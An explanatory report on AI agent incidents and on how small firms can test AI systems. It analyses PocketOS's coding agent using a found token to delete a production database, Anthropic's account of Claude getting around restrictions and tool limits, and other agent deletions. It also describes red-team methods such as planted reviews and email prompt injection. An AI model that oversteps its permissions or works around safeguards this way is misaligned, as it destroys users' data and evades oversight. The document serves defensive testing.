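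### What is established and what is not

Railway confirmed the central facts. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that an agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He prints the same command as Crane. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch, the purpose of the token and the nine seconds. Crane had good reason to blame his suppliers, but he also published details that embarrass his own company, and Railway has not disputed the sequence of events.

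Later reports are less reliable. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but that Friday was the 24th. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) calls the token an AWS key, a key for Amazon's hosting service, but Railway issued the token and describes it as its own, with access to everything in the account. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes a 30-hour outage and the loss of all backups. But 30 hours was how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post, and at least one usable backup survived.

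The most quoted evidence is the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied "I guessed instead of verifying", listed the rules it had broken, and wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

That may be what went wrong, but the confession is weak evidence for it. When Crane asked, the model had no record of why it had produced the earlier request, beyond whatever text was still in its context. In such a conversation, a model is likely to produce a contrite explanation whatever the actual cause.

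The confession is more useful where people can check it. In it, the agent quotes a rule against destructive commands, which Crane says matches Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's rules. So the agent probably had a written rule in its context and deleted the database anyway. The quoted rule is about commands in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, and doesn't mention live databases, though a careful employee would have understood that it applied even more strongly to them.

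Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when the data was recovered. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production systems, but he does not establish whether PocketOS had turned on a guardrail that covered this request.

### Removing each cause in turn

The deletion had at least four causes: an agent that acted without checking, a token with far too many rights, a hosting service that deleted data immediately, and backups stored with the data. For each cause, the table shows what would probably have happened if it alone had been absent.

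| Change | Does the agent delete the volume? | What PocketOS loses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops and asks about the mismatch | No | Nothing, but the token stays in the file |
| The token can only change domains | No, Railway refuses the request | Nothing, unless the agent finds another token |
| Railway waits 48 hours before erasing the data | Yes, but Crane can undo it | Perhaps an hour of service |
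| PocketOS has a fresh backup elsewhere | Yes | Several hours of service and the newest data |

Any of the first three changes would have prevented the data loss, and the fourth would have kept it small, so it is hard to say that the AI alone destroyed the database. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, asked in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* why anyone gave an agent production credentials without a circuit breaker. The criticism is slightly unfair because, by Crane's account, nobody gave the agent the token, but PocketOS left it where the agent could read it, which had the same effect.

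Crane writes that every Railway token had full rights. Abdelwahab replies that some tokens were limited to a workspace, a project or an environment such as staging, though he concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. He seems to be right that PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token. But these options mostly limit where a token works, and Crane needed to limit what it could do. If his domains belonged to the live environment, a token restricted to that environment might still have been able to delete its database.

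Railway had designed its API, the interface for other software, to delete volumes immediately, although customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to change their mind. A week after the incident, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that it had extended the delay to API requests.

It is less clear what happened to the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He does not specify which copy PocketOS's data was restored from. PocketOS could not restore the data without Railway's help, and for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

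### What a tester could have reported

A penetration tester who gets into a developer's computer normally searches it for passwords and tokens, much as the agent did. She could have used Crane's token to list the company's projects on Railway, without deleting anything, and reported that anyone who read the file containing it could control the live database. She would have had a thief in mind, but revoking the token or replacing it with one that had fewer permissions would also have stopped the agent. A conventional test was more likely to find this cause than the other three.

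She would have found the token only if the firm had included developers' computers in the scope. A small software company that pays for a few days of testing may well spend them on its public website, which did not contain the token.

Anyone who read the documentation could have seen the other weaknesses in the hosting. A thorough tester might have mentioned them, but trying to restore the previous night's backup on an empty server would have revealed the backup problem faster than any penetration test.

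The tester would almost certainly have missed the agent's own behaviour, because the usual definitions of penetration require an attacker and the agent was not one. She would have had no reason to give the firm's programming assistant a task in the staging environment with the wrong password and watch what it did.

### Whether better models end the problem

Opus 4.6 had known weaknesses of this kind. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic's own report on the model described risky actions taken without permission and "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests, describes a stress test in which researchers had already written the start of the model's work. Opus 4.6 behaved destructively in 40 to 48 per cent of cases, compared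 with 18 to 25 per cent for the newer Mythos Preview.

Those percentages come from a test designed to provoke failures, so they do not describe ordinary work. In Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview, fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's individual responses got around a restriction. At that rate, a firm that gave its agent 1,000 tasks a year, with 50 responses each, could still see up to five such cases, most of them probably harmless.

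Deletions have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case that a developer reported on Reddit. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command starts by emptying a scratch copy, called a "shadow" database, but the agent gave it the address of the live database instead. The command wiped all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews. Backups and other copies saved much of the data, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site.

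The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer within minutes, which was too late to save the tables but better than the behaviour Abdelwahab describes. He writes that an agent which makes a mistake "tends to keep going".

In September, an agent rebuilding a test environment deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. Fadilpašić (2026) identifies the agent as Anthropic's Claude Code in *'I broke something'*. The test folder contained Windows junctions, pointers to folders stored elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The deletion also ruined the version history, and there was no remote backup.

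In all three cases, something that looked like test material led to live data. A better model may recognise this more often, but even a very capable agent may mistake a live database for a spare if the address contains no sign that customers depend on it.

A third story, from October, was probably not an AI incident. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated a claim by anonymous sources that an agent had wiped a finished season of a Swedish reality show. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. Outsiders can't check TV4's findings, but those findings are better evidence than an anonymous claim.

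Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is more informative about causes because the company could examine its own records. It describes four kinds of action by Claude: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

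Most of these actions followed a pattern that Anthropic calls persistence, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). When Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The PocketOS agent did much the same when its credentials failed. Developers train agents to finish tasks, so an agent can treat a wrong password as another problem to solve.

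Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the cases, but adds that people give agents vague tasks every day. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations while it reviewed its safeguards. A small firm can't retrain the model as Anthropic can, so it has even more reason to limit what its agent can reach.

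None of this gives a failure rate, because nobody has counted the tasks that agents were given. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The rate would be one in a thousand if those cases came from 188,000 tasks, but one in a million if they came from 188 million.

### Protections, from cheapest to most expensive

Keeping live credentials away from the agent costs almost nothing. The bicycle shop's developer can run the agent under its own computer login, with access only to the test site, and store the live shop's passwords where that login cannot read them. Before starting the agent, the developer should search the project's files for old tokens and revoke any they find. Railway also offers agents a connection that uses short-lived permissions and leaves no token on the disk. An agent can still misuse permissions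 it legitimately has, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

If the agent does need a token, it should have the narrowest one available, preferably with an expiry date. Many tasks need only read access. As Crane discovered, a token's name doesn't reliably show what it permits. A developer can check whether a token is too powerful by creating a worthless test volume and seeing if the token can delete it.

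Delayed deletion is often free, but the owner has to choose a host that offers it and confirm that it applies to deletions requested by programs as well as those made on its website. Railway's 48-hour delay would have protected PocketOS's data, but a delay on deleting volumes doesn't help when a tool empties the tables inside a volume, as happened in July.

A backup kept elsewhere protects against both kinds of accident. It requires a monthly fee, and somebody has to practise restoring it. The copy should be with another company, under a login that the agent cannot use, or one bad command could still delete both the original and the backup. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Developer’s AI agent nukes live code and backups* recommends keeping copies in several places in case one fails. With a nightly backup, the shop would lose at most a day of orders. PocketOS's customers could have protected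 themselves similarly by exporting the coming week's bookings to a spreadsheet every evening, even if they knew nothing about their supplier's agents.

Human approval takes the most effort because someone has to review requests every working day. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 20 seconds to read, the developer spends more than an hour on it and will soon start clicking "yes" without reading. It is better to require approval only for commands that delete or overwrite data or change the database's structure. Software outside the model has to enforce this, since PocketOS's written rules did not stop the agent. Crane wants the approval to arrive by a separate route, such as a text message, so that the agent cannot supply it.

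An approval step also depends on the reviewer understanding the command. The request to Railway contained the word "volumeDelete", so an attentive person would probably have refused it. The July command was dangerous because of one database address among its settings, but its name suggested a harmless comparison, so a tired developer could easily have approved it.

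## How to test what an AI system does

A conventional penetration tester at PocketOS would have looked for ways into the database but would not have checked what the coding agent might do to it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a wider test in which the tester also tries to make the AI misbehave.

### A wider definition of penetration

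In a conventional test, the tester succeeds by getting access to something or disrupting it. Under the proposed definition, she also succeeds if she makes the AI act against the system's purpose. Before the test, she and the firm write down an operational objective, which is an outcome the system must preserve. They also write down a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is and what that person can reach. She then has to show that such an attacker could realistically make the AI act against the system's purpose.

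Allahbakhsh and colleagues divide an AI system into three layers. The table applies them to the bicycle shop's chatbot when customers ask about refunds.

| Layer | At the bicycle shop |
|---|---|
| Computational resources | The website, the chatbot plugin, its access token, the system prompt and the returns page |
| AI-governed behaviour | The chatbot's answers, and any requests it makes to other software, such as a refund tool |
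| Operational objectives | No customer receives a promise of a refund that the returns page rules out |

A conventional tester attacks a system's resources and works out what damage would follow. The paper argues that an attacker can now change an AI system's behaviour directly, while leaving every resource intact, by planting text that the system reads as part of its job, such as the helmet review.

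### Testing the refund chatbot

The proposed test has six steps. At the shop, they might go like this:

1. **Define the objective.** Nobody can test whether a chatbot is "reliable". They can test whether it ever promises a refund after more than 30 days.
2. **Map the behaviour.** The tester lists everything the AI does that affects refunds. This includes any summary that an employee reads before approving one.
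3. **Find what an attacker can influence.** A stranger can type into the chat window and post a review, but would have to break in to change the returns page.
4. **Define failure.** Any answer that gives a period longer than 30 days counts, and a clumsy sentence doesn't. A wrong promise that staff can correct is less serious than a refund the software pays automatically.
5. **Run the scenarios.** On a test copy of the website, the tester asks about refunds 50 times. She then adds a review claiming that the shop now accepts returns for 60 days, and asks 50 more times. She records the model version, the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the answers.
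6. **Report the evidence.** "The chatbot was fooled" is too vague. A useful finding would be that a stranger without a login can post a review that makes the chatbot promise 60 days in 12 of 50 conversations, compared with none of 50 without the review.

The test can end in five ways.

| Outcome | What it would mean at the shop |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | The review repeatedly makes the chatbot promise 60 days |
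| Conditional penetration | It does so only with certain settings, such as when the plugin puts reviews in the system prompt |
| Behavioural susceptibility | The review changes the answers, but the chatbot still says 30 days |
| Non-security model failure | The chatbot promises 60 days without any attack |
| No penetration observed | The chatbot says 30 days in every trial, though another attack might work |

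Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate their method with an imagined assistant that ranks security alerts. They do not report trying it on a real system, so nobody knows yet whether it finds more problems than a good tester would without it.

### Failures without an attacker

Most of the harm in the earlier cases would count as non-security model failure. Air Canada's wrong answer, the unfair scores from hiring software and the deletion at PocketOS would not be penetrations even under the wider definition, because no adversary caused them. The paper lists "agentic misalignment" among the problems it covers, but an agent that goes wrong on an ordinary task doesn't meet the paper's definition.

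The paper excludes such failures so that not every model error becomes a security finding, and suggests that ordinary errors may belong to quality assurance instead. That makes sense in a company with a quality department, but in a firm of ten people nobody else is likely to catch them. The owner could receive a clean report on a chatbot that misquotes the returns policy to one in fifty honest customers.

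The shop can close much of this gap at little extra cost by having the tester also report every wrong answer to the 50 ordinary questions in step five. She already needs to ask these questions, which contain no attack, for comparison.

### The case for ordinary testing

Some testers would say they already cover AI. Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) treats an AI feature as one more item in the scope, so a firm can include its chatbot in its yearly penetration test. Schellman, which sells such tests, advises firms to work out the worst thing that could happen through their AI and have the tester try to cause it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed something close to this two years later.

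Schellman also warns that ordinary web flaws remain when a firm adds AI to an application. A model provider such as OpenAI secures its own servers, but the customer still has to protect its access token, control how its website displays the model's answers, and monitor use to avoid a huge bill. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* likewise warns that attackers still target the infrastructure around a model, which firms often leave untested to save money.

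The earlier cases support much of this, since ordinary testing could have found the forged conversation histories in chatbot plugins, Bondu's open console and the powerful token at PocketOS. Even Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept that compromised resources will remain the most important route in many systems. Nobody has counted the losses from each kind of failure at small firms, so it is hard to say which kind matters more overall.

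A tester looking for ways to attack a chatbot may never check its ordinary answers. It makes sense for a small firm to pay a specialist to look for common security flaws, which takes technical skill, and to have its own staff check the answers, since they know the right ones.

### AI red teaming and what it costs

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully, to find out how and how often it does. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, includes simulating harmless as well as hostile users. A red teamer can pose as a confused customer who asks unclear questions, so the method can reveal faults that the wider penetration test would disregard.

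IMDA contrasts red teaming with a benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions and a method for marking the answers. A benchmark is easy to repeat and works well for problems the firm can foresee. A red teamer can react to each answer and continue for an hour, which is how PIRG's testers found Kumma's worst replies. A firm that can't afford to build a benchmark can use red teaming instead.

Software can do some of this work. One model writes an attack, the system under test replies, a model scores the reply, and the first model tries again with a better attack. *What do you mean by AI testing...?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes tools that generate such tests and mentions Giskard, garak and PyRIT. Singapore's Project Moonshot is another free toolkit. Someone has to install these tools and connect them to the chatbot, so they are better suited to firms with a programmer.

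Specialist red teaming is expensive. Forrester told buyers in 2025 to expect to pay $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of everything from the model to the servers. In the earlier example, a wrong promise about a helmet cost the bicycle shop €18, so the shop would have to make more than a thousand such promises to lose as much as the cheapest test costs. That test could still be good value for a toymaker, or for a software firm whose agent can reach its customers' data.

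The price of a conventional penetration test depends on how many systems the firm includes and how long the tester spends on them. An owner who already buys these tests can ask for a separate quote for an extra half-day testing the chatbot.

It also helps to ask exactly what the tester will do, because sellers use the terms differently. Schellman says that a penetration test of AI can also be called AI red teaming, while OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* covers AI red teaming and leaves conventional penetration testing to other guides. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked specifications for top-tier AI red teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security, which suggests that buyers still lack an agreed standard. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells red teaming and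 could benefit from such a standard.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the shop's chatbot gives a wrong refund period in 2 per cent of conversations. Each conversation has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding the error, and the chance that ten conversations all avoid it is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent. Someone who tries the chatbot ten times therefore has only about an 18 per cent chance of seeing the fault. With 150 trials, the chance is about 95 per cent.

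If a fault appears in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* test conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| True rate of the fault | 10 trials | 50 trials | 150 trials | 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |

The same formula applies when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, 300 trials would still produce no failures about 5 per cent of the time. So after 300 clean trials, a rate of about 1 per cent remains possible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the chatbot has 2,000 conversations a month, that rate would mean about 20 wrong answers a month. The real number may be zero, but the test can't establish that.

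A quick way to find this limit is to divide three by the number of clean trials, which gives 2 per cent for 150 trials and 6 per cent for 50.

Rare faults take far more trials to detect than most people expect. To detect a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 92,000 prompts. A footnote in IMDA's guide suggests roughly 10,000, but that many would reveal the fault only 63 per cent of the time.

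#### Independent trials

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the owner writes 30 questions and asks each one ten times, she has 300 conversations. If every question has a 2 per cent chance of a wrong answer each time, she will almost certainly see at least one wrong answer.

But the 2 per cent could also come from a single question, perhaps about returning a child seat, that the chatbot always gets wrong and that makes up 2 per cent of what customers ask. If that question isn't on her list, asking each of her 30 questions ten times will never reveal the problem. Even if she drew the 30 at random from real conversations, she would have only about a 45 per cent chance of including it. With 300 questions drawn the same way, the chance would be 99.8 per cent.

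Repeating a question shows whether the answer varies, but new questions are more useful for estimating how often customers get wrong answers.

#### Trials that resemble real use

The trials also have to resemble real conversations. Customers misspell things, ask about two orders at once and leave out the date of purchase, whereas employees know what the shop calls its products and tend to write clear questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) address this problem for NIST, the American standards agency, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to Future Ethics' summary, they argue that evaluators often confuse accuracy on test questions with accuracy more generally.

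Unlike ordinary customers, attackers search for the wording most likely to cause a failure, and they can reuse it once it works. Even an attacker who learns nothing between attempts and has a 1 per cent chance of success per message has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 messages. The 300 clean trials could not rule out that 1 per cent rate. A low failure rate with ordinary questions is therefore no evidence that the chatbot will resist attacks.

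Finally, whoever marks the answers must be able to recognise a wrong one. Using a second model to mark them saves time, but IMDA warns that such models can mark inconsistently or prefer longer answers, and recommends that people check a sample.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, system prompt, documents and tools that was tested. If the supplier changes the model or the owner adds a sentence to the system prompt, any of the chatbot's answers can change, so 300 trials without a failure before the change don't show how it behaves afterwards.

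A change can also make the chatbot better in one way and worse in another. For example, if the owner instructs it to be more generous to unhappy customers, it may become more polite but also start offering refunds after 40 days.

IMDA recommends repeating the original tests after a significant change to the model, system prompt, features or connections to other software. It suggests running a smaller selection of those tests at scheduled reviews, and advises firms to add questions when users report problems that the tests missed. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would also retest after changes to the AI's permissions or the documents it can search.

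The supplier may not announce a change, so the shop could ask the same 20 questions on the first working day of each month. If an update causes wrong answers in 10 per cent of conversations, 20 independent trials have an 88 per cent chance of showing at least one. If the rate is 2 per cent, the chance is only 33 per cent, so a single monthly check would probably miss the problem.

Comparing two small tests is also hard. If the shop finds three wrong answers in 150 trials before an update and six in 150 afterwards, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. The owner should still correct the six answers, but shouldn't conclude from this that the update made the chatbot worse.

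### The available guides

An owner looking for official help will find several guides, most of them for larger organisations. CSET's *What Do AI Standards Mean for Small and Medium Enterprises* says that most guidance on good AI practice implicitly assumes abundant resources. The most technical guide is the *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. NIST's nearest equivalent is a January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

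| Guide | What it tests | Skill needed | What is missing for a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | 32 tests of applications, models, infrastructure and data | A security tester or AI engineer | A short selection for a firm that only rents its AI |
| NIST draft | Language models and agents, through automated benchmarks | Technical staff | Red teaming and other kinds of test |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and New Zealand partners | Nothing directly; it offers a checklist | None | Any procedure for testing |
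| IMDA | Invented answers, bias, undesirable content, data leakage and resistance to attacks | A developer, though an owner can follow parts of it | Methods designed for agents |

Besides attacks, OWASP's 14 application tests cover hallucinations, biased content, unsafe outputs, the limits on an agent's behaviour and people's over-reliance on AI. A tester who used them would look for most of the problems that the wider definition of penetration leaves out. Some of OWASP's other tests, such as the one for poisoned training sets, need access that a shop with a rented chatbot doesn't have.

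NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation, and plans guidance on other types of evaluation. Its other recent work doesn't give small firms that guidance. *Cyber AI Profiles* (Farmer and Abutouq) describes a draft NIST profile from December 2025 that helps organisations manage AI-related security risks. Defense One (2026) describes a NIST evaluation programme that starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

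#### The small-business checklist

The Australian and New Zealand guide is the only one of the four written for small business owners. It appeared on 14 January 2026, according to the NCSC, and ends with nine statements for the owner to tick. In shortened form, they are:

- I understand the benefits and risks of using AI in my business.
- I know what information we can safely share with the tool.
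- I have checked what data it collects and where it stores them.
- I know whether my business or the supplier owns the data.
- I have confirmed whether the supplier will train models on our data.
- I know where and how to check the tool's answers.
- I have given my staff security training on AI.
- I have checked that the supplier takes security seriously.
- I know what to do if there is a security incident.

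An owner can work through this list in an afternoon, and doing so might have prevented a breach like the one in New South Wales. Four of the nine statements concern data, and only one concerns the chatbot's answers. An owner could truthfully tick every box without ever asking the chatbot a question. Elsewhere, the Australian Cyber Security Centre tells firms to watch for unusual behaviour and have a qualified person review a chatbot's legal, medical or financial advice before anyone acts on it. It doesn't say how many answers to check or how many mistakes are too many.

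### A one-day test for a ten-person firm

The bicycle shop can combine the checklist with IMDA's advice and do a useful test in one day. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It also advises firms to set the pass mark before they see results, so nobody lowers it afterwards.

The plan below needs two employees, one of whom knows the shop's policies well. The shop's developer prepares a test copy of the website beforehand and, on the morning of the test, starts restoring the latest backup to an empty server.

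| Time | Task | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 | List every AI tool, what it can read and what it can do. Go through the nine-point checklist. Write down the pass marks. | A tool that nobody approved, or a permission that nobody can explain |
| 10:00–11:00 | Take 50 different questions from old customer emails, remove personal details and write down the right answers. Include some that the website doesn't answer. | A question on which the two employees disagree, because the policy itself is unclear |
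| 11:00–13:00 | Ask the chatbot each question three times, always in a new conversation. | A wrong promise, or an invented answer where it should have said it didn't know |
| 14:00–15:00 | One employee plays a confused customer in long conversations. The other tries to get a bargain and plants a review on the test copy. | Unsafe repair advice, an unauthorised discount or obedience to the review |
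| 15:00–16:00 | From an ordinary account, ask the office assistant for salaries and passwords. Email that account a harmless instruction, such as to end every summary with the word "marmalade", and ask for a summary. | Access to private files, or "marmalade" in the summary |
| 16:00–17:00 | Check the restored backup. Use a worthless test volume to see whether the coding agent's token can delete it. | A backup that doesn't work, or a token with more rights than the agent needs |
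| 17:00–17:30 | Save the questions, answers, settings and date. Decide what to fix and when to test again. | No named person for a repair |

Two people can do the chatbot test in two hours, which gives them about a minute and a half for each of the 150 conversations. Before trying any attack, they should check that the supplier's terms allow it. If they have no test copy, they should leave out the planted review, since real customers could read it.

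The pass mark should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. The shop might accept two vague answers about opening hours but none that tells a customer to ride with a cracked fork. For serious harm, IMDA recommends allowing no failures in the test. IMDA also reports that Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, by default requires 95 per cent of responses to be safe when prompts are designed to provoke bad ones. That standard would be too low for ordinary refund questions, because a 5 per cent failure rate would mean 100 wrong answers in 2,000 conversations.

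At €30 an hour, two people's time for the day costs about €500. If the chatbot fails, the cheapest fix may be to limit what it does, for example by having it link to the returns page instead of explaining it. The shop could also restrict the coding agent's permissions, as PocketOS should have done.

### Limits of the one-day test

The 150 conversations contain only 50 different questions. If a fault affects 2 per cent of answers at random, the test has a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the fault affects one kind of question, the chance falls to about 64 per cent, even when the 50 questions are a fair sample of what customers ask. After a clean result, the true fault rate could still be as high as 2 per cent in the first case, or 40 wrong answers a month, and nearly 6 per cent in the second, or almost 120 a month.

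The afternoon's attacks are even weaker evidence. Two bicycle sellers trying for an hour may find an easy attack, but if they fail, a skilled attacker with a week might still succeed. The assistant may ignore the "marmalade" email but obey a better one. The shop also can't look for flaws like EchoLeak on Microsoft's servers.

The plan leaves out hiring software because forty applicants are too few to measure bias, and a day of testing with invented CVs would not change that. It also doesn't cover what staff paste into personal ChatGPT accounts, unless staff mention it when the two employees list the tools in use. If there were time, it would be worth giving the coding agent a few practice tasks on the test site, but a few successes would not rule out the agent deleting something once in a thousand tasks.

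Much of the remaining uncertainty about the chatbot comes from testing it with so few questions. The shop can reduce this uncertainty after the test by having an employee read 20 randomly chosen customer conversations a week, or about 1,000 a year. At two minutes each, this takes 40 minutes a week. The conversations contain real questions in customers' own words, and the sample will include answers from each new version of the model.
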